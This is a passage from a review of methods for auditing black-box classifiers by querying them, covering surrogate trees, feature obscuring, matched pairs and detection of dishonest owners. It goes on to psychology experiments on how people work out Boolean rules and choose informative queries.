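| Forged banknotes | 68 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Fetal heart traces | 106 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Phishing websites | 122 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Smartphone motion | 257 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 76.9% | 76.3% |

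Across five kinds of black box and the first three datasets, the SVM method produced smaller trees than the committee in 14 of 15 cases, with roughly the same fidelity. On the smartphone data, which have over 500 features and six classes, its trees were larger in four of five cases. On fairly simple data, then, around 100 queries can give a tree with fewer than ten leaves that is right about nine times in ten. Zhou and colleagues did not report whether the recovered trees tested the same features as the hidden ones, which would have been a more informative comparison.

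### Obscuring a feature to measure indirect influence

A lender's classifier may have no field for race but use postcodes, which in a segregated city reveal it. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) wanted to measure this kind of influence without retraining the classifier. Their method removes a feature from the data and alters all the others so that none of them reveals the removed one. They then run the unchanged classifier on the altered data and record how much accuracy it loses.

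Suppose the feature to remove is membership of group X or Y, and another feature is income. Three people in X earn 20, 30 and 40 thousand, and three in Y earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand. The method matches people by rank within their group and moves each matched pair to its midpoint, so both groups end up with 30, 40 and 50. Income now says nothing about the group, but the richest person in each group is still the richest, so income can still help to predict who repays a loan. (With more than two groups, the method uses the median.)

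To test the method on known rules, Adler and colleagues made up 6,000 items in two classes. Feature A was the item's row number i, B was 2i, C was −i, and the last two features were a random number and a constant. They trained an SVM and a decision tree, and the resulting tree had a single test, on feature A. For each feature, they made 11 versions of the test data, from unaltered to fully obscured. With about 2,000 test items, this required about 22,000 queries per feature. The table compares each model's accuracy after a feature is fully obscured with its accuracy under an older method, by Henelius and others, that replaces the feature's values at random. Chance accuracy is 50%.

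| Feature removed | Tree: randomized | Tree: obscured | SVM: randomized | SVM: obscured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 50% | 87% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% | 87% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 53% | 88% | 50% |
| Random number | 100% | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both methods are right about the tree, but they measure different things. Randomizing B shows that the tree doesn't use B. Obscuring B removes the information that B shares with A, and without that information the tree does little better than chance. A low score after obscuring a feature therefore doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Small drops also mean little, since obscuring the random number lowered the tree's score by 4 points even though the tree doesn't use it.

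The score also depends on the classifier being reasonably accurate. On a German credit dataset, the ranking of features was mostly noise, which Adler and colleagues attributed to poor models. They fixed this by counting how many of the classifier's original outputs stayed the same when a feature was obscured, instead of how many true labels it got right. This gave clear rankings, and it suits outside auditors, who often don't know the true labels.

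The method alters each remaining feature separately, so it cannot guarantee that it removes all influence, as its authors acknowledge. Two features might each carry no information about race but predict it when combined.

### Matched pairs, and an interaction that single changes miss

The random pairs in *XAudit*'s test are matched pairs, whose two inputs differ in only one attribute. If the model gives the two inputs different outputs, the auditor has a concrete example of the attribute changing the result. On decision trees trained on census, land-cover and credit data, the average number of queries random pairs needed to reveal that the attribute mattered ranged from 9 to 905.

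The average of 905 came from a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, 20 of which tested the customer's sex. An average that high means that fewer than one random pair in 400 had different outputs. The test with 299 pairs reliably finds an effect on 1% of pairs, but it would have missed this rarer effect at least half the time.

The effect of changing an attribute depends on the rest of the input. Suppose a lender's classifier takes four yes/no features: whether the applicant moved recently (a), is self-employed (b), rents (c) and has a second bank account (d). It refuses an applicant only if a and b are both yes. The auditor starts from an applicant with all four features set to no.

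| Features turned on | Queries | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 1 (a with b) |

After the first five queries, the classifier looks exactly like one that approves everybody. The interaction appears only when the auditor changes a and b together. To put a number on it, count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect:

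[f(a,b) − f(none)] − [f(a) − f(none)] − [f(b) − f(none)] = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

If the two effects were additive, the result would be 0. With 20 features, testing the original input and every change to one or two features takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 queries. Testing changes to three features would add 1,140.

The auditor could instead keep changing one feature at a time but vary the starting applicant. Two applicants who differ only in b will then get different outputs only if they moved recently. If half of the starting applicants moved recently, half of the pairs will show a difference, but if only 2% did, the auditor will need 50 pairs on average to see one. Even then the auditor knows only that b matters. To learn that it matters just for people who moved recently, they have to compare the pairs whose outputs differed with the pairs whose outputs matched.

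Methods that rate each feature by how well it predicts the output on its own have a different blind spot. Koriche and Bounia built a rule they call the Synergy Trap to expose it. In its three-feature version, the output is positive whenever a distractor feature is on. When the distractor is off, the output is positive if the other two features have the same value. Their measure of error is the chance that two random inputs that agree on the selected features still get different outputs:

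| Features selected | Error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3/8 |
| The distractor | 1/4 |
| The distractor and one other | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 |

A greedy method, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step, picks the distractor and then stops because neither of the others helps. With 16 features in total, it did this in 28 of the 30 runs on traps of three or more features. Koriche and Bounia's own algorithm, which looks for groups of features, found the right ones in all 40 of its runs.

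But the algorithm again needed a very large number of queries. For three relevant features out of 16, the paper's formula and settings give about 1.6 billion, even with one-hundredth of the samples its proof requires. Matched pairs would work well here, because half of all random pairs that differ in one of the two hidden features have different outputs.

These traps also seem less dangerous in practice than the made-up rules suggest. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. But Koriche and Bounia reduced every feature to yes or no and drew the features independently, which could hide or weaken some interactions.

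### Asking for explanations along with labels

Some services return more than a class. If a decision tree also returns the path of tests that led to its output, the auditor can look for the attribute on that path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes a value that the path tested to send the next input down another branch. In *XAudit*, this method took an average of 2 to 54 queries on the trees that took 9 to 905 with random pairs. For the credit tree with 1,030 nodes, the number fell from 905 to 54.

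The comparison slightly favors the explanations. A trained tree can test a feature and return the same class on both branches, so finding sex on a path shows that the tree tests it, but not that it ever changes the output. The random pairs showed that sex does change the output in some cases.

Explanations can also help an auditor recover the entire rule. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed how to copy a decision tree exactly if the service returns an identifier for the leaf that each input reaches. The number of queries then grows no faster than the square of the number of leaves, up to a logarithmic factor, but it can grow exponentially with the tree's depth if the service returns only labels.

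Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, replaced leaf identifiers with counterfactuals, which services are more likely to offer. A counterfactual is the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. In their example, a hidden tree divides a square with sides from 0 to 1 into two classes. The attacker queries the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the service returns the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second coordinate changed, so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4. The attacker cuts the square there and repeats the procedure in each piece. The attacker learns from the next answer that there is a threshold at 0.7 on the first coordinate. When the service finds no counterfactual inside a piece, the whole piece has one class.

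The extracted tree matches the original model on every possible input. The method also works for random forests, since any forest is equivalent to some single tree. In the worst case, ten features with one threshold each create 1,024 separate regions, and the method needs 2,047 queries. It also assumes that the service always returns the closest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region, which few real services would do.

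### When a surrogate matches the outputs but uses other features

Adler and colleagues' made-up data contain a clear case of this failure. They fitted a tree to the SVM's outputs. The tree had a single test, on feature A, and matched the SVM on 100% of the training data, but the SVM also responds to B and C. Randomizing B alone changed 13% of the SVM's outputs and would change none of the tree's. B is always twice A in the data, so, as with the permitted and forbidden features described earlier, only inputs that break this relationship can reveal the difference.

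Bastani's sampling produces some such inputs, because it models the data as a set of clusters and varies the features independently within each cluster. Zhou's method can't, because it draws its queries from real records. But an item with A = 10 and B = 5,000 will never occur in use, and it is debatable whether the classifier's behaviour on such an item should count. That behaviour matters if B might later change without A. If the auditor is only concerned that the classifier uses some piece of information, they don't need to know which feature carries it, and obscuring is the better tool.

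A stricter remedy requires the surrogate to agree with the classifier on every possible input. Khouna's method achieves this for trees and forests, given its extensive access. But checking that two models always agree can be difficult even for someone who can see both. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard.

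Fidelity can also mislead in another way. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed what made it better than a simple model. In several cases they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores explanations by how well one can predict from them, and found these predictions only slightly worse than the black box's. It acknowledges that an explanation spread over forty features would score well on this measure but be useless to a practitioner.

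### When the owner recognizes the audit

An owner who can tell audit queries from ordinary ones can answer them differently, for example with a second, well-behaved model. Telling them apart may not be hard. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, argued that randomly generated queries look nothing like genuine inputs, so a service could detect them even if an attacker spread them over many bots that each sent only ten. The paper was about model theft, but the same detector would also flag an auditor's random queries.

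Unusual inputs are the best way to detect a surrogate that relies on the wrong features, but they are also the easiest for the model's owner to spot. Queries taken from real records, as in Zhou's method, are much harder to recognize, but they don't separate the effects of correlated features.

If the owner answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers alone, so *XAudit* suggests having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. The auditor would still have to make sure that the third party received the model in use. One way is to collect decisions that people have already received and resubmit their cases. If the model under audit differs from the deployed one on 5% of such cases, resubmitting 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. This works only if the deployed model hasn't changed since those decisions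 were made and the owner can't tell which cases the auditor holds.

An owner might also give honest labels and false explanations. *XAudit* works out how to check two kinds. For a claimed counterfactual, the auditor can query it to confirm that its class is different, then sample inputs that are closer to the original. Any closer input with a different class exposes the lie, although finding none doesn't prove honesty. The other kind is an anchor, a region in which the owner claims that a certain share of inputs get the same class. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the standard bound requires

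2·exp(−2 × 0.05² × n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 738 queries.

That figure is for one explanation. Testing plain matched pairs takes only 59 pairs, or 118 queries, to find an attribute that changes the output in 5% of pairs. *XAudit* therefore advises auditors who suspect lying to ignore anchors and test pairs instead.

An auditor can check every explanation a model's owner releases, find them all correct, and still miss the part of the rule that the owner wants to hide. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), the owner chooses which true explanations to release, anticipating an attacker who will fit a surrogate tree to them. On three lending datasets, the chosen explanations never covered an applicant whom the model would have refused, while LIME's explanations wrongly covered between 3% and 20% of refused applicants.

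## Laboratory experiments: people recovering small logical rules

Psychologists have set people two different tasks using circuits like the one with three switches and a light. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, who review their results in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, let students flip the switches and asked them to describe when the light came on. Lee and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *A theory of reverse engineering and its application to Boolean systems*, showed students what the light did at every setting and asked them to draw wiring that would do the same. Only the first task required students to recover a rule by querying. The two are easy to confuse because Kettner and colleagues used principles from the drawing experiments to predict how well people would describe circuits.

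### Trying the switches and describing the rule

In the 2011 experiment with free choice of settings, 28 students each worked on nine circuits. Each circuit had three switches that controlled a light, and Goodwin and Johnson-Laird chose the circuits' rules to differ in complexity. All the switches started off. The students pressed numbered buttons to flip them, submitted the setting and saw whether the light came on. They could stop whenever they chose, but they could not take notes. They then wrote down, in their own words, when the light came on. Two people scored the descriptions independently and arrived at nearly the same accuracy. Correct descriptions of when the light was off also counted.

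The students gave a correct description in 82.5% of cases. This rate comes from Kettner and colleagues' re-analysis, where it was the accuracy of a model that always predicted a correct description.

There were only eight settings, however, so a student could try them all and then only had to remember the answers and put them into words. The experiment therefore tests how well people summarise a small table from memory. It provides little evidence about whether they choose informative queries, because anyone who assumes nothing about the rule needs all eight queries anyway. The 82.5% figure also does not apply to larger classifiers, where nobody could try every input or remember all the answers.

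It is hard to tell why a student's description was wrong. The student might have skipped a setting, forgotten an answer, or known what the light did but worded it badly. A correct description may not show that the student noticed a pattern, because the scorers judged accuracy and not brevity. A student who just listed every setting that turned the light on would presumably have passed.

### How the students worded the rules

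Most studies of this kind of rule ask people only to sort examples, which is easier to score than a description of the rule. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird argue that descriptions can reveal more. Only 2% of their students' descriptions (about five, for 28 students and nine rules) matched the shortest formula for the rule using "and", "or" and "not".

Most of the descriptions were lists of alternative cases joined by "or". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think this reflects how people store such rules. On their account, people form a separate mental model (a representation of one possibility) for each positive instance, then merge models that differ only in a feature that doesn't affect the classification.

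For example, the light in the circuit "(a or c) and not b" comes on for a alone, for c alone, and for a and c together. When a is on and b is off, c makes no difference, so two of the three cases merge into "a on, b off", and the case with c alone stays separate. Someone who describes these two models will write something like "a is on and b is off, or c is on and the other two are off". That is correct, but it mentions features five times, while the shortest formula mentions them three times.

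Many students also used words that fall outside "and", "or" and "not" altogether. They compared switches, counted them or referred to all of them at once, and this often made the description much shorter than the formula:

| What the student wrote, in substance | Shortest formula | Feature mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches 1 and 2 are in the same position | (a and b) or (not a and not b) | 4 |
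| The switches are all on or all off | (a and b and c) or (not a and not b and not c) | 6 |
| The light is off if all three are to the right, otherwise on | not (a and b and c) | 3 |

People found the rule in the second row easy, although every theory of difficulty that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird reviewed predicted it would be hard. The description suggests why it was easy. The same kinds of wording appeared in a second experiment. The student in the third row described the one setting that left the light off instead of listing the other seven.

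Rules written in students' own words can also be ambiguous. One student wrote that the light comes on if the "sum of the switches turned to the right is more than two". If "sum" means the number of switches turned to the right, the light needs all three and comes on at only one setting. But the switches were numbered, and if the student was adding those numbers, the light comes on whenever switch 3 is to the right or switches 1 and 2 both are, which covers five settings. The two scorers agreed closely, which suggests that such cases did not affect the overall results much.

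People may find these shortcuts less often when they query a real classifier. Three identical switches prompt people to count and compare them, but "all the same" is not an obvious pattern to look for when the features are an applicant's age group, postcode and employment status.

### Drawing a circuit that does the same thing

Lee and Johnson-Laird use "reverse engineering" more narrowly than most people who write about black boxes. They mean working out how to combine familiar components to reproduce a system's behaviour, and they treat finding out what the system does as only the starting point. Their example is a hall light with a switch at each end. Most people know that either switch will turn the light on or off, but few could wire it.

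Each switch in their circuits has one terminal on one side and two on the other, and its lever connects the single terminal to the upper or the lower one. An "and" circuit has the two switches in a row, so current has to pass through both. An "or" circuit gives the current two separate routes. The hall light is an exclusive or, which means it is on when exactly one switch is up. Its circuit has two wires between the switches, one from the upper terminal of a to the lower terminal of b, and the other from the lower terminal of a to the upper terminal of b. Current therefore flows only when the levers point in opposite directions.

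In the first experiment, 18 Princeton undergraduates with no knowledge of switch circuits tried to draw all three circuits. For each one, a computer displayed the four possible settings in turn and showed whether the bulb was on. The students had seven minutes per circuit and could draw as many diagrams as they liked. Lee and Johnson-Laird then repeated the experiment with 12 new students, who had real switches, wires, bulbs and batteries.

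For the second experiment, they disguised the same three problems as plumbing. A pump had to drive a turbine only when two taps were in the right positions. Twenty students worked on both the circuits and the pipes, with 11 minutes per problem, and thought aloud as they drew. The share of students who found a correct solution was similar throughout:

| Task | And | Or | Exclusive or |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
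| Drawing circuits (18 students) | 89% | 61% | 28% |
| Building real circuits (12 students) | 92% | 42% | 17% |
| Drawing circuits, thinking aloud (20 students) | 100% | 45% | 20% |
| Drawing water pipes, thinking aloud (the same 20) | 100% | 45% | 15% |

Students did not seem to notice that the pipes and the circuits were the same problem. Four solved the exclusive or in the version they did first, but only one of them solved it again in the other.

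### Why a failed drawing is not a failure to find the rule

The computer showed the students every row of the table, so they did not have to work out the exclusive or, and the last column does not show that most people cannot. In the first experiment the rows appeared one at a time, so a student could have forgotten one. In a later experiment all four rows appeared together and students had ten minutes, but only 38% of Princeton students solved the exclusive or.

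Lee and Johnson-Laird wrote a computer program that had the same trouble. It had the complete table for each circuit and added wires at random, subject to a few sensible constraints. Some applied to single wires (for example, a wire should not connect a terminal to itself) and others to the whole circuit (for example, the battery must connect to at least one switch). In 20,000 attempts per circuit, the program found a working "and" 4,881 times, a working "or" 1,359 times and a working exclusive or only 6 times. Because the program already had the rule, its failures show how few of the possible wirings produce an exclusive or.

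Many of the students' errors were also about electricity. About half of the students in the second experiment at some point drew a wire between two terminals of the same switch, which is useless because the switch itself makes that connection.

Lee and Johnson-Laird cite experiments on other tasks in which people found exclusive or easier than "or", both when they drew conclusions from statements and when they learned a rule from examples. Their explanation is that an exclusive or is true in two cases and an "or" in three, so there is less to keep in mind. But people who have to build the circuit find exclusive or harder, because they cannot deal with one switch at a time.

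A person with a complete table can always build the circuit by following a fixed procedure. Lee and Johnson-Laird show a general circuit for three switches that has a path for each of the eight settings, and the builder only has to cut the paths for the settings at which the light should stay off. This is the wiring equivalent of a lookup table, and they thought it very unlikely that an untrained person would think of it. Someone who copies a classifier in software avoids this obstacle because a program can store the table directly.

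### Three switches

With two switches, a circuit in which neither switch can control the light by itself always has two positive instances. Lee and Johnson-Laird therefore used three switches so that they could vary that number separately. They showed students all eight settings at once and gave them ten minutes for each of five circuits. The students could also use yoked switches, which are joined by a bar so that they move together.

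Almost nobody solved the last two circuits, so Lee and Johnson-Laird also scored each student's best drawing by how many of the eight settings it got right:

| The light is on when | Positive instances | Solved, of 20 students | Average best score, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three are on | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| a is on, and so is at least one of b and c | 3 | 11 | 7.2 |
| a is on, or b and c are both on | 5 | 11 | 6.7 |
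| Only a, only b, or all three are on | 3 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Exactly one is on, only a and b are on, or all three are on | 5 | 0 | 4.4 |

(The formula that Lee and Johnson-Laird give for the last circuit produces three positive instances, although they say it has five. The table assumes that the formula contains one "not" too many.)

In the second circuit, the light is off whenever switch a is off, and in the third, it is on whenever a is on. Lee and Johnson-Laird call such circuits partly independent, because one position of a single switch is enough to determine whether the light is on. In the last two circuits, no single switch position determines this, and only one student solved either of them. Lee and Johnson-Laird excluded four other students who had either ignored the instructions or solved none of the problems, so the success rates might otherwise have been a little lower still.

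On the last two circuits, the students' best drawings did worse on average than trivial ones. A drawing with no wires keeps the light off, which is correct for five of the eight settings in the fourth circuit, and a bulb permanently connected to the battery is correct for five of the eight in the fifth. The correct answers were on the screen, so anyone who could read it could have predicted the light perfectly. A drawing score is therefore almost no evidence of whether a student could predict the output.

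There is even some evidence that the students had noticed the interactions. Yoked switches suit circuits in which the switches' effects depend on each other. Of the 16 students who used them, 11 did so on more of the dependent circuits than the partly independent ones, and only two did the opposite. The students apparently saw that they needed something of the kind but could not put it together. Lee and Johnson-Laird never asked them to state the rules, so it is unclear how many could have.

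### Turning a switch upside down

The last two experiments tested whether the physical layout of a circuit was part of the difficulty. A circuit for "a and b" has all its switches the same way up, while one for "a and not b" needs one switch upside down. With exclusive or, the negated form has the simpler layout. A light that comes on when the switches are in the same position needs no crossed wires or inverted switch, but a light that comes on when they are in different positions needs one or the other.

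Twenty Princeton students tried all six circuits, and so did 20 students in Hong Kong, half of whom had studied science at school and half arts. None of the Hong Kong students reported having met circuit problems before. The table gives the percentage who succeeded:

| The light is on when | Princeton | Hong Kong, science | Hong Kong, arts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a is on and b is on | 95% | 100% | 90% |
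| a is on and b is off | 93% | 80% | 60% |
| a is on or b is on | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| a is on or b is off | 58% | 50% | 10% |
| They are in the same position | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| They are in different positions | 38% | 30% | 10% |

The two rules in each pair of rows are equally complex. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" on switch b turns one into the other, so their formulas are equally long and they take the same number of queries to identify. But students did worse, or no better, whenever a switch had to go in upside down. Differences between single cells are unreliable because each Hong Kong group had only ten people, but the overall effect was statistically significant in both experiments. Part of what makes a circuit hard to draw is therefore unrelated to how difficult its rule is.

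The science students solved more circuits than the arts students and were faster, but both groups found "and" the easiest to draw and "exclusive or" the hardest.

### One output at a time

Unlike the program, the students in the second experiment did not wire things up at random. Lee and Johnson-Laird expected them to start in one of two ways. They could work output by output, building something that works for a single setting and then altering it to fit the next, or component by component, working out what a single switch does before adding another. The students worked output by output in 92% of cases.

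Lee and Johnson-Laird classified each attempt by the first complete circuit the student drew. If it contained both switches, the student was probably trying to reproduce one setting, and if it contained one switch, the student was probably studying that switch. They used later drawings and the students' comments to help classify doubtful cases. When the first drawing was already the correct solution, only the comments could show the strategy. The 92% therefore depends partly on judgement, but the imbalance is too large for a few misclassified attempts to matter.

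One student's attempt at the "or" problem with pipes shows how the method can go wrong. She first built a system that ran the turbine when both taps were on. She then added a branching pipe so that the turbine would also run with only the first tap on, and made a similar change for the second. All three positive instances now worked, but she had not gone back to check the case with both taps off, in which the turbine should not run. Water could now get through in that case too, so the turbine never stopped.

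Lee and Johnson-Laird argue that working component by component is less useful for such circuits, because looking at one switch of an "or" circuit reveals little. This is true of an exclusive or, but seems wrong for "or". If switch a is on, the light is on whatever b does, which is a good place to start. One of their own students started there. She noticed that the bulb always came on when a was on, and drew a circuit with only that switch. She then considered what should happen when a was off and added b, which gave her an unusual but correct circuit.

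Starting from the cases that turn the light on is consistent with how most students in the 2011 experiment described their rules, which was to list those cases. The two experiments suggest a common habit in how people organise answers they already have. They do not show that people look for positive instances when choosing queries, because Lee and Johnson-Laird's students chose no queries and the 2011 students had only eight settings to choose from.

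### The three principles of difficulty

Lee and Johnson-Laird summarise their theory in three principles. A system should be harder to reverse engineer if it has more variable components, if more of its states give a positive output, and if its components depend more on one another. They regard dependence as by far the most important. Their evidence for the three principles is very uneven.

They did not directly test the effect of the number of components, but inferred it because people did worse in the three-switch experiment than in the others. However, all 20 students solved "a and b and c", so an extra switch doesn't always make a circuit hard.

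The evidence is mixed on whether rules with more positive instances are harder to work out. "And", which has one positive instance, was consistently easier than "or", which has three. But in the three-switch experiment, 11 students solved the partly independent circuit with three positive instances and 11 solved the one with five. Circuits with more positive instances took longer to solve, but the differences in scores could have been due to chance.

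Dependence had a large effect on difficulty in every experiment. In an "and" circuit, either switch can turn the light off on its own, and in an "or" circuit, either can turn it on. In an exclusive or, the light always depends on both switches. The exclusive or was harder than "or" despite having fewer positive instances, so dependence outweighed the number of instances.

But circuits with dependent switches are also bigger. In the three-switch experiment, they needed nearly twice as many wires as the partly independent ones. Lee and Johnson-Laird reply that this is unavoidable, because both positions of every switch have to be part of the circuit. They may well be right, but then their experiments cannot separate the difficulty of understanding an interaction from the difficulty of wiring it. An auditor who wants to know how two features combine in a classifier has to understand the interaction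 but does not have to build a circuit.

The principle is also too imprecise to apply mechanically. Lee and Johnson-Laird say dependence varies by degree but give no formula for it, and they class "and" and "or" together as partly independent. Kettner and colleagues instead give "or" as an example of independent switches and "and" as an example of dependent ones. Yet in both circuits, flipping one switch changes the light only if the other is in a particular position.

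## Laboratory experiments: how people choose their queries

A person with three on/off switches can try all eight settings, so it hardly matters which one they try first. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and few people would try them all, so they have to choose which ones to test. A badly chosen query can give them no new information.

### The expected information of a query

In the earlier example of the lender with a cut-off score, suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be 100, 200 and so on up to 800. Submitting a score of 400 leaves four candidate rules whether the lender approves it or refuses it. If the lender approves a score of 100, the cut-off must be 100 and the search is over, but seven times out of eight the lender refuses it and seven candidates remain. Submitting 800 is pointless, because the lender will approve it whatever the cut-off is.

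The expected information of a query puts a number on these differences. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same query, it is

I = Σ p(a) · log₂(1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, and p(a) is the probability of answer a given what the investigator knows so far. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question.

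| Score submitted | Candidates that predict approval | Expected information | Candidates left, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 4 of 8 | 1 bit | 4 |
| 100 | 1 of 8 | 0.54 bits | 6.25 |
| 800 | 8 of 8 | 0 bits | 8 |

The result depends on how plausible each candidate is. If the investigator has reason to give a cut-off of 100 a 50% chance and to split the rest equally among the other seven, submitting 100 yields 1 bit of information on average, while submitting 400 yields only 0.86. Experimenters who grade people's queries must therefore make an assumption about how plausible those people found each candidate.

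### Searching for a boundary

In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues (2008) gave 33 students a cut-off problem. The students saw alien eggs on a screen, with shapes that varied continuously from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the usual animal changed. Fourteen students chose which eggs to hatch, 13 saw random eggs, and six saw eggs chosen by a search algorithm. Everyone did five sessions of 45 eggs. In one session the animal always matched the egg, and in the others it was wrong 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the time. After every third egg, the students marked where they thought the boundary was.

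When wrong animals were rare, students who chose their own eggs located the boundary more accurately than students who saw random ones. Their error also shrank exponentially, as theory predicts for chosen queries, but slowly. The table shows how many queries it took to halve the error, calculated from the published decay rates, and the most information a single query can provide at each noise level.

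| Wrong animals | Most information per query | Queries to halve the error: students | Queries to halve the error: algorithm's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 bit | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | about 140 | about 140 |

The guarantee is conservative. With no wrong animals, testing the middle of the remaining range halves the largest possible error with every query, so the students in the first row were even further from the ideal than the table suggests. Their eyesight may explain part of the gap. Two eggs had to differ by about 6% of the whole range before people could notice the difference. Perfect halving brings the largest possible error below that after four queries, and from then on even an ideal searcher with human eyesight could hardly have improved.

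At 40% noise, the students who chose their eggs did no better than those who saw random ones. This is weak evidence that they chose badly, because even 45 perfectly chosen queries would have provided at most 1.3 bits in total, barely enough to halve the range once. The result at 20% noise is more informative, since 45 queries could then provide up to 12.5 bits.

Choosing eggs also looks effective here partly because the students learned so little from random ones. At noise levels of 10% and 20%, the group with random eggs showed no significant improvement over a session. The six students with machine-chosen eggs did best at high noise, but almost all of them noticed that the computer's eggs were closing in on the boundary and gave the latest egg as their answer. Castro and colleagues doubted that these students had learned the boundary.

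### The 2-4-6 task

A search for a boundary has an obvious structure, since every answer means "further left" or "further right", but in many real problems people don't know what kind of rule they are looking for. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set fitted. They could see all the earlier answers on a record sheet, and were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

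The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos.

One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. Four of the possible rules are "consecutive even numbers", "going up in twos", "going up in equal steps" and "going up". If these four are equally likely, here is what various sets are worth:

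| Numbers tried | Rules they fit | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12 | all four | 0 bits |
| 1, 3, 5 | all but "consecutive even numbers" | 0.81 bits |
| 1, 2, 3 | "equal steps" and "going up" | 1 bit |
| 1, 2, 5 | "going up" only | 0.81 bits |
| 6, 4, 2 | none | 0 bits |

Her first three queries ruled out none of these candidates. Someone who believes the rule is "going up in twos" learns the most from 1, 2, 3, which they expect to fail. They would also expect 6, 4, 2 to fail, but it fails under all four rules, so it would not help them tell the rules apart.

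The students whose first answer was right had tried eight sets on average before giving it, while those whose first answer was wrong had tried fewer than four. The first group had also tried many more sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. The others could have done the same without thinking of a better rule. As Wason points out, they only needed a set that resembled the earlier successes but broke their own rule.

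Being told they were wrong helped many of the 22 students, and ten gave the correct rule at their next announcement. Angluin's oracle gives the same kind of answer when it rejects a proposed rule without a counterexample. Other students announced the same rule again in different words. The student who began with 8, 10, 12 went on to announce that the middle number is the average of the other two, and then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount. Of the 31 sets that students tried immediately after a wrong announcement, 16 still fitted the rule they had just been told was wrong.

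### When positive testing works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy, which means testing cases you expect to be positive. They argue that it differs from trying to protect a belief, because a positive test can prove the belief wrong. Whether a test does so depends on how the believed rule relates to the true one.

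Someone might believe that the numbers go up in twos. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", positive testing works, because the set 1, 3, 5 fits the belief but gets the answer "no", which shows that the belief is wrong. Testing sets that don't go up in twos would never reveal the mistake, since they break the true rule as well. If the true rule is "going up", positive testing fails, because every set that goes up in twos also goes up. Wason deliberately chose a rule of this second kind.

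Klayman and Ha then ask which test is more likely to expose a wrong rule when nobody knows how the believed rule and the true one overlap. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 transactions as fraud. An investigator's rule also picks out 100, of which 80 are among those flagged, so it wrongly picks out 20 transactions and misses another 20. A positive test, which queries a transaction the rule picks out, exposes an error 20 times in 100, while querying one of the other 900 does so 20 times in 900, or about 2%. In general, if both rules pick out the same share p of cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to reveal an error, which is nine times here.

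So positive testing is a good default when positives are rare and the believed rule is about as broad as the true one. In the 2-4-6 task, positives are fairly rare, since about one in six random sets goes up. But "going up in twos" covers only a tiny fraction of those, so the believed rule is much too narrow. An investigator who has seen only a few positives can easily form a rule that is too narrow in the same way.

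Positive tests find false alarms, while negative tests find missed cases. An auditor who worries about people the rule overlooks should therefore test negatives, even if each query is less likely to turn up an error.

Changing the labels can help too. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and others in which the answers were "DAX", meaning that the numbers went up, and "MED", instead of "yes" and "no". People made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem far more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of each. Many classifiers have names for both classes, which might encourage the same approach.

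### One hypothesis at a time

The students in the 2-4-6 task seemed to consider one rule at a time. In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, Song, Baah and colleagues (2022) tested this on a problem with several features and unreliable answers. They asked 102 people online to build icons from three colours, three shapes and three textures. For each type of feature, people could choose one or let the computer choose, and each icon earned a point or nothing. In each game of 30 icons, one, two or three of the feature types mattered, and each type that mattered had one rewarding feature. People knew how many types mattered in half of the games. An icon earned a point 20% of the time if it had none of the rewarding features and 80% of the time if it had all of them.

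The researchers fitted four models to people's choices and measured the average probability that each model assigned to the choice a person actually made. For each type, people could choose one of three features or none, so there were 64 possible choices and random guessing would score 1.6%.

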